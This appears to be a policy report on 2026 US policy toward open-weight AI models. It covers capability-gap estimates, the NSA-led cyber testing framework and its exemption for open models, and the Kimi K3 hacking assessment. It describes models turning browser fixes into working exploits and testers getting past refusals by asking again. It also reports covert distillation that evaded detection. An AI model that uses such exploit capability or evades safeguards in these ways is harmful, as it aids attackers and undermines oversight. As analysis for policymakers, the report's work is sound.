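| GLM-5.3 | Open | By August 21 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed (limited release) | April | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Later in 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scores between closed models released in March and April, which were seven and six months old in October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

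Epoch AI's gap looks longer than the four months that the UK AISI found on narrow tasks, mostly because Epoch AI counted back from October instead of from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 was already out by August 21, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) named it as one of the open models behind a breakout summer. The first closed models to score at least 160 came out in April, so the gap in Epoch AI's data is less than five months if it is counted to GLM-5.3's release, which is how the UK AISI counts.

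An average over many tests can also hide a dangerous new skill. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, although its cyber index score is five points lower. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from alarm about open ones, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached a similar result in October. Its *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. An official with a threshold for this skill would have had to act then, regardless of the average gap.

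### Five gaps for one model

Published estimates of how far a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trails closed ones vary by a factor of four. DeepSeek's own estimate comes from its technical paper, as reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Who compared, and on what | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using the benchmark results DeepSeek published | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
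| DeepSeek, in its technical paper | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | None named (below Sonnet 4.5) | At least 7 months |
| CAISI, overall score | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The choice of benchmark explains most of this. CAISI included private tests, on which V4 Pro did worse than on familiar public ones. Old tests also can't show a gap once every good model gets nearly full marks. On competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to measure every past model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Scales like CAISI's and Epoch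 AI's partly avoid this problem by linking older and newer tests through the models that took both.

Scores also depend on the testers' effort. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The same model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment with the UK AISI. Differences of this size can move a model past a closed one with a similar score and change the gap by a month or two.

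None of these testers fine-tuned the models for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. Those refusals may have had little effect on the hacking results, since V4 Pro refused the UK AISI's requests only occasionally, and the testers got past this by asking again. They could matter much more in biology, where refusals had hidden some of gpt-oss's ability.

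It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. The UK AISI found that it narrowed for hacking between 2025 and 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap was about three months in October 2025 and averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI put the later gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A one-month change is small compared with the differences between methods, so neither result is enough to establish a trend.

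### Who keeps measuring

Epoch AI measures the gap most regularly. Besides its general and cyber estimates, it published an estimate in September 2026 of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. The UK AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and plans to keep testing leading open-weight models and measuring the gap. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an overall gap of four to eight months, based on external data.

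CAISI assesses models one at a time. After assessing V4 Pro, it published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Fasano and colleagues mention an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17. Together, these assessments could serve as a running record of the gap between open and closed models. But CAISI decides which models to include and when to publish, and readers have to work out most of the gaps from its scores and dates.

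No US body appears to have a duty to do more. The AI Action Plan is not law, and it recommended a different comparison. CAISI has no statute that could require it to track how far open models trail closed ones. The measurement the NTIA wanted now exists, and American officials can read it for free, but they depend on a private research group and a foreign government to keep producing it.

None of these groups' estimates gives a comparable gap for biology. The UK AISI has scored leading models against scientists with doctorates. It also found that non-experts using such models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A gap for biology could be measured by running the best open-weight models through the same tests and comparing their release dates with those of the first closed models to reach the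 same scores. OpenAI came close to this when it tested gpt-oss on biology, but it did not look for the earliest closed model at the same level.

Testing the leading closed models would have given no warning of sexual images made without consent, because open models were already ahead of closed ones in causing that harm.

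## The 2026 testing framework and its exemption for open models

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump told officials to set a threshold for dangerous AI capability, which the White House had not done in the AI Action Plan a year earlier. The threshold covers only hacking. Officials then wrote a framework for reviewing models that cross it and, according to several news reports, exempted open-weight models.

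### From Mythos to the executive order

The order responded to the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the general public for safety reasons. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints.

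As the NTIA had expected, a dangerous capability appeared first in a closed model, and the government learned of it while the developer still controlled who could use it. But nobody had agreed in advance what to do, so the White House had to work out its response afterward.

Trump postponed signing the AI executive order in May. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models, while the signed order asks for 30. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the final text nearly identical to it. If the leaked draft was the one Trump postponed signing, the text changed very little during the delay.

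### What section 3 orders

Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, Homeland Security, and the Department of War (formerly Defense) 60 days to act. The Department of War was to work through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three departments only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions CAISI.

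The departments first had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models have crossed it, or both. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

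The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

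In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

The order does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. As written, it would cover a model once its hacking ability passed the threshold, even if the developer planned to publish the weights. The framework later introduced the exemption for open models.

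Other parts of the order don't mention open-weight models but could reduce the harm from them. Section 2 directed Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Patching a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whichever model they use. Section 2 also directed Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The NTIA had suggested measures like these.

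The best case for the order as a policy on open weights is that defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can find them. This works only if the patches reach users before those open-weight models do, and it can easily fail. Epoch AI describes GLM-5.3 turning Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### How voluntary the reviews were

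On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

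The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that has opposed Trump on many subjects, concluded that these steps amounted to a licensing system. But it conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets and liked the AI Action Plan, similarly called the result "a de facto licensing regime."

The think tank also called the June actions a stark contradiction of the order. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the promise not to require licenses covers only section 3, and Commerce acted under its separate export control powers. But the distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to take part. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought bypassing the review would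 be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

The ban on Fable had ended by early August. The Commerce Department could not have forced the withdrawal of an open-weight model, so the government's strongest known action against an AI model depended on the model being closed.

### What is known of the framework

On August 3, the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Several of them had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework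 to resemble evaluations already under way.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's text comes from anonymous people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* gave the fullest account. A covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework excludes open models and includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

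Two other news organizations confirmed the exemption. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who described it. Ramkumar's sources said that the framework asks companies to submit only closed American models that perform at the state of the art on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

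The sentence about released open models is partly a reassurance, since a voluntary framework cannot restrict anything. It may still have some practical effect, because an official could not easily cite the framework as grounds for ordering distribution platforms not to carry restricted weights, an option the NTIA had considered.

Axios also described how a review would work. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a Fortune newsletter, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

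Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more accurate, because a model's abilities can change late in training. But it also gives the government much less notice than the reporting rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have.

### What "state of the art" means

Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The first term matters particularly for open-weight models because it could mean two different things.

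It could refer to a fixed level of ability. If the NSA set the threshold at the level Mythos Preview had reached in April, every later model that was as good at hacking would count, including cheap ones and, eventually, many open-weight models. Trump seems to have had something like this in mind, because the order calls for a threshold.

"Frontier" could also mean close to the best model available at the time. The Center for American Progress described it this way, as a moving benchmark. A model with the abilities of April's Mythos might then need review in 2026 but not in 2027, even though it would be just as dangerous to a hospital running old software. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so they would rarely need review even without an exemption.

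The NTIA's method requires a fixed threshold, because one that rises with the best closed models can't show when a given ability will reach open-weight models. Ramkumar's sources had a more immediate worry that developers and the White House might disagree about which models the framework covers.

### The reasons for the exemption

The White House declined to comment to Axios, so the reported reasons for the exemption come from journalists and unnamed sources. The main one is competition. Ramkumar described the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that the administration did not want heavy regulation to make the United States lose its race with China. American open-weight developers compete directly with Chinese ones, which would not be waiting for a federal review. A month's delay would matter because the best Chinese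 open-weight model can be only about two months behind the best closed models.

But closed models also compete with Chinese ones, so the same concern applies to them, and the administration still asked their developers for up to 30 days. The administration would need another reason to treat open-weight developers differently.

Open-weight models may have been exempted because they are weaker, but that is a poor argument for an exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open-weight models did not yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models, which was true in August. But a threshold based on capability already leaves out weak models, whether their weights are open or closed, so the exemption affects only open-weight models strong enough to cross the threshold.

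Industry pressure may also have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the August 4 meetings. Nvidia staff then took part in those meetings, which covered open models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nvidia has also published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that the country needs a strong open ecosystem more than any one frontier model. The meetings show that Nvidia had access to the people making the decision, but not that Huang asked for the exemption or that officials would have decided differently without that contact.

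### Objections to the exemption

Nolan pointed out that the exemption seems to cover the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It does, but removing it would not have changed much for them. Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer models for NSA testing, and CAISI can test the weights once they are public, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

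The exemption matters more for American open-weight models, because CAISI has not published evaluations devoted to them either. Several of their developers were at the White House on August 4, so officials could easily have asked for early access to the models.

The exemption also means less scrutiny for the kind of release that can't be undone. If an American company trains a model as good at hacking as the best closed one and sells access through its own service, the NSA can designate the model, the government can test it for up to 30 days, and trusted partners can use it to fix their systems first. The framework provides for none of these steps if the company publishes the weights instead, so a company that dislikes the review could avoid it that way. Most companies with a model that good would rather sell it, so this may not happen often, but a single release would be enough to make the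 model's hacking abilities available to anyone.

Open-weight developers also complain that the exemption may hurt them. Nolan reported that some of them were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had "approved". Allowing open-weight developers to opt in would address this complaint and cover some of the gap. This would not require a new order, because section 3 is open to any developer.

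### Objections to the secrecy

The order requires a classified benchmarking process but not a secret framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, drew this distinction in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report (Mitchell, 2026). He accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the tests, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

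Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing. The security argument is strong for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train on published questions and attackers might learn from them. It is much weaker for the list of models covered, the meaning of "state-of-the-art" or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would learn none of these.

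In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026). In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan argued that secrecy helps the largest companies because officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Meta and Nvidia attended, so officials heard from some publishers of open weights, but those are two of the largest companies in the world, and their problems differ from those of a university group or a startup.

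Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to give a civilian-led body oversight of frontier AI, said this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

The secrecy may have extended to CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the order. CAISI published assessments of Chinese open-weight models in July and September, so the pause probably either didn't cover those or didn't last. But if it covered American models, outside researchers lost a possible source of the early warning that the NTIA wanted to get from closed models.

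### What happened after August

The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell reported on August 5 that, a day earlier, officials had told industry representatives they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Mitchell's sources gave no date for a decision and did not say what would prompt one.

The framework's text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* listed which models the framework covers among the things the public still did not know. While the text stays secret, officials could add open-weight models, or decide not to, without most developers finding out.

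The White House's second voluntary arrangement was an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump and six AI companies signed it in late September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The NTIA had also wanted audits, but by the government or independent examiners. The Associated Press described the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

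On October 4 Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

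The task force is also responsible for putting the accord into practice, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted the task force to make the security of open-weight models a priority. This is an outside recommendation, but the task force could take it up. The NTIA's program never had a coordinating body of this kind.

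The exemption covers releases like Amazon's Ergo, an American model whose weights came out on December 1. Under the terms that sources described in August, Amazon did not need to submit it. Ergo would probably have fallen outside the framework even without the exemption, because it was well behind the best closed models when it came out. The framework does not stop companies from asking CAISI to test open-weight models under separate agreements.

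### Compared with the NTIA's design

| | NTIA's recommendation, 2024 | Order and framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight models, with closed ones tested as early warning | Closed American models at the state of the art |
| Risks | A portfolio, including unlikely risks | Hacking |
| Who decides | The agency responsible for each risk | The director of the NSA |
| Deadline | None | 60 days |
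| Publicity | Results public as far as possible | Classified tests and a secret framework |
| When a model crosses the threshold | Officials consider limits on models, controls on materials or other measures | The government gets up to 30 days' access, then trusted partners get early access |

The order improved on the NTIA's advice in some ways. It named the officials responsible and gave them a deadline, which they met. As the NTIA had wanted, it also bases the threshold on what a model can do rather than on its size.

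The framework covers a much narrower range of risks. A closed model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not cross the order's threshold unless it was also good at hacking. Axios' phrase "national security risks" might cover biology, but Ramkumar's sources described only cyber benchmarks, and the order also mentions only those. CAISI can still test for biological risks by agreement with developers, but no threshold for those tests is known. The NTIA's firmest evidence of harm was sexual images made with small open-weight models, which fall outside the framework because of the models' size, their open weights and the type of harm.

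The two designs also use thresholds for different purposes. The NTIA wanted a model that crossed a threshold to prompt a decision about the risk, while the order gives the government and its partners access to such a model before everyone else. Neither the published order nor the accounts of the framework specify what happens if the tests go badly. Commerce has already shown that it can use export controls on a closed model.

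The NSA's tests could still serve the NTIA's original purpose. When a closed model crosses the threshold, officials could start preparing that day for open-weight models with the same ability. But neither the order nor the reported terms of the framework make anyone responsible for doing this.

Open models may soon match a model like Mythos. Officials finished the framework by August 1, and by August 21 Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers found to have abilities similar to those of Mythos. No version of the framework would have required Z.ai to show GLM-5.3 to the American government before releasing it.

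## Kimi K3 and the government's response, July to December 2026

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AISI published test results for a Chinese model, Kimi K3, four days before its developer released the weights. CAISI had published all its earlier reports on open-weight models after the weights were released. K3 was also better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, so this is the closest real case to the situation the NTIA designed its program for. Over the next four months the administration made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, but it appears to have adopted no measure against the model itself.

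### Eleven days in July

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K2 Thinking, began offering K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as an online service on July 16. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web programming, a first for a Chinese model, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

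Moonshot had said it would publish the weights later in July, and the testers expected them by July 27. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* confirms that Moonshot uploaded the full set that day and describes the release as one day early. The weights came with a custom license, and other companies can now run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

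For eleven days, anyone, including government testers, could use K3 while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights. CAISI and the UK AISI took seven of those days to produce a joint assessment. That was fast, but it left four days for any decision based on the results, and Moonshot, which controlled the weights, was in China.

### What the testers found

The testers used two measures of hacking ability. The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's internal software that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage: crashing the program, then reading and changing its memory, then taking control of what it does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

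The other was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that the UK AISI had used in its study of the gap. These are the results from UK AISI / CAISI, with the more exact ExploitBench averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
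| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was well behind the best American models on everything, and it never finished an exploit. But it beat GLM-5.2, which the testers called the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. It also completed the whole network attack once. Four publicly released closed models had done this in earlier tests, but the testers named no open-weight model that had.

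K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is a serious weakness in a hosted service, and it means that an attacker who downloads the weights may not need to remove the safeguards.

### How much weight the results can bear

The testers called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

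Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who ran K3 22 times would have about a 90% chance of at least one success, if the runs were independent. At 0.3%, all 22 runs would probably fail.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, its builders had deliberately included an attack path, and the model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. The testers drew a suitably narrow conclusion, that K3 could break into "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if it had that access and a person directed it to attack. Many small businesses and local governments run such systems.

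Some of the limits could make the test understate the risk. A test of the hosted model can't show what people might do with the weights, such as training the model further on hacking problems. OpenAI had tried this with gpt-oss and gained little, but K3 is a much larger and newer model. The UK AISI planned to put K3 through the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once it could download the weights. Those tests would show more of what K3 could do, but by then Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

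### Two readings of the same scores

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the assessment to declare American dominance in AI, as he had done with the DeepSeek report the year before. The leading American models scored more than twice as high as K3 on ExploitBench, which gives his claim some support.

They also show that the best open-weight model got six steps further through the network attack within about a month. The NTIA had asked the government to watch for this kind of progress. American leadership does not protect a hospital from an attacker who has downloaded K3.

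The comparison with American models is even less reassuring because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. The Decoder thought those models' most advanced hacking skills were nearly impossible to reach through the public versions, which keep the safeguards on. K3 attempted the same kinds of task without being modified. It may therefore have been more useful to someone planning a break-in than a stronger closed model that refused to help. The testers did not measure this, although it directly affects K3's marginal risk.

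No American agency had published a threshold for deciding whether an open-weight model like K3 called for action. If officials had agreed in 2025 to review their options when an open-weight model first completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 would have met that threshold. If they had instead chosen arbitrary code execution on a recent browser flaw, K3 would not have met it, because it fell short of that on all 41 tasks. Either threshold would have been defensible, but officials had not publicly committed to one, so Lutnick could treat the result as good news and nobody could point to a commitment that contradicted him.

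The NSA was working on a classified threshold that month, but it would not have settled the matter either, because the accompanying framework applied only to closed American models.

### The accusations about chips and copying

The White House's strongest public complaint about K3 was about how Moonshot made it. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, wrote on X in the week of the assessment that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this and kept changing how it got access to avoid detection.

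Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate but objected to covert distillation. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House. Kratsios, a senior official, made his accusation in a post and published no evidence with it that outsiders could check.

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained a lot of programming and very little exploit development. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into skills that customers pay for.

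If The Decoder is right, there is some good news for the NTIA's method. Filters on closed models would be slowing the spread of the most dangerous skills to open-weight models, which would take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability. A crackdown on distillation would then mostly hold back harmless abilities, because the filters already hold back much of the rest.

### The measures officials considered

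Most of the administration's options for responding to Chinese open-weight models predated K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, from August, lists them. In 2025 officials had considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department had weighed restrictions based on supply-chain security, as well as the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a license. The NSA and the White House's cyber office had considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Officials were also increasingly discussing distillation. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

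Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that K3 had packed a year of unresolved debate into one news cycle. In August, Axios concluded that the administration's approach to Chinese open models was "far from resolved". Joseph Hoefer, who follows AI for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the new testing framework was never going to be the right tool for K3, and that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

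Industry opposition was one of two obstacles. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models after hearing some officials suggest that export controls on Chinese open models were coming in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't mean open models should be free of any duty to reduce risk. That criticism is fair, because most of the debate in the summer of 2026 was about whether to ban Chinese models, and much less of it concerned what a developer or hosting company should have to do about a model that attempts cyberattacks on request.

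The other obstacle was diplomacy. In June, before K3, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Trump then hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24. On the day the summit opened, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observed that AI safety was on everyone's mind but that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. Hedlin wanted the United States to make developing its own safer open-weight models a national priority, which would give users an alternative to K3 without preventing them from using it.

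### What export controls can still do

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by Lawfare in September, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

Khawam's opening example is the Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Commerce required a license to give any foreign person access, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off the copies of K3 that people have downloaded.

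The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, called the application of export controls to a Chinese model file already on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas "unsettled at best". It also pointed out that an open model running on the user's own hardware sends nothing to China, so measures that target Chinese apps for collecting people's data do not affect it.

The Entity List is limited in a related way because it mainly governs what others may send to a listed company, though Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a license. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and software, but would not in itself seem to forbid an American from downloading a file the company had already posted. Another Lawfare article, from June, made the same point about the Entity List, sanctions and prosecutions, which restrict what goes into Chinese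 AI development, not what comes out. It added that Chinese cities were competing to subsidize that development, for example through Beijing's vouchers for computing power.

Hosting is a more promising place to restrict a model of K3's size. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent it from a company that runs it in a data center. An order that made American hosts liable for breaches would give them a motive to refuse K3 or add filters. It would do little about foreign hosts or criminal groups with enough money to rent bare servers, and people will eventually build smaller models with the same abilities.

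Any American rule requiring a license for weights would also have to withstand legal challenges. In October, Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The NTIA had mentioned the same problem in 2024, and it remained unsettled.

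The table shows what each measure could have done about K3 after July 27, and each measure's status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Likely effect on copies of K3 already public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List for Moonshot | Little or none, but harder for Moonshot to train a successor | Not among the November additions |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Could deter American companies from dealing with it | Apparently not adopted |
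| Liability for American hosts | Could limit the easiest way to use a model this large | Apparently not adopted |
| Supply-chain restrictions | Could keep it out of some American products | Apparently not adopted |
| Advisory against Chinese models | Could persuade cautious businesses, but not attackers | Apparently not adopted |
| Action over distillation | None, but could slow successors | Mostly by the AI companies themselves |
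| Controls on overseas computing | None, but could slow successors | In force since November 19 |

### What took effect by December

The main government measure was the Commerce Department's November rule on chips and data centers. Its new part restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers outside China by requiring licenses, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips that they could not import. Kratsios had complained of a similar practice, saying that Moonshot was using GB300s in Thailand.

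A few days later, Commerce added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Most belong to or have ties with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials had been investigating since 2024. Exporters now need a license to send the seven companies anything covered by American export rules, and Commerce will review applications with a presumption of denial. Commerce cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred.

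Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is on that list of seven. The company on it closest to a developer of open-weight models is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. Commerce listed Apex over chips, too.

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by improving their safeguards. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this was one reason Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November as planned. The new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models and expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

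If these forecasts are right, the controls could do more about the next model like K3 than any measure officials debated in the summer. Slower Chinese releases would give policymakers more time, since the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. But the forecasts come from anonymous people and were made when the rule was a week old, and the companies they describe have an interest in how Washington sees the rule's effects. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than four months after K3. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three to four times its size. A developer that can do this needs fewer chips, so limits on computing slow it down less.

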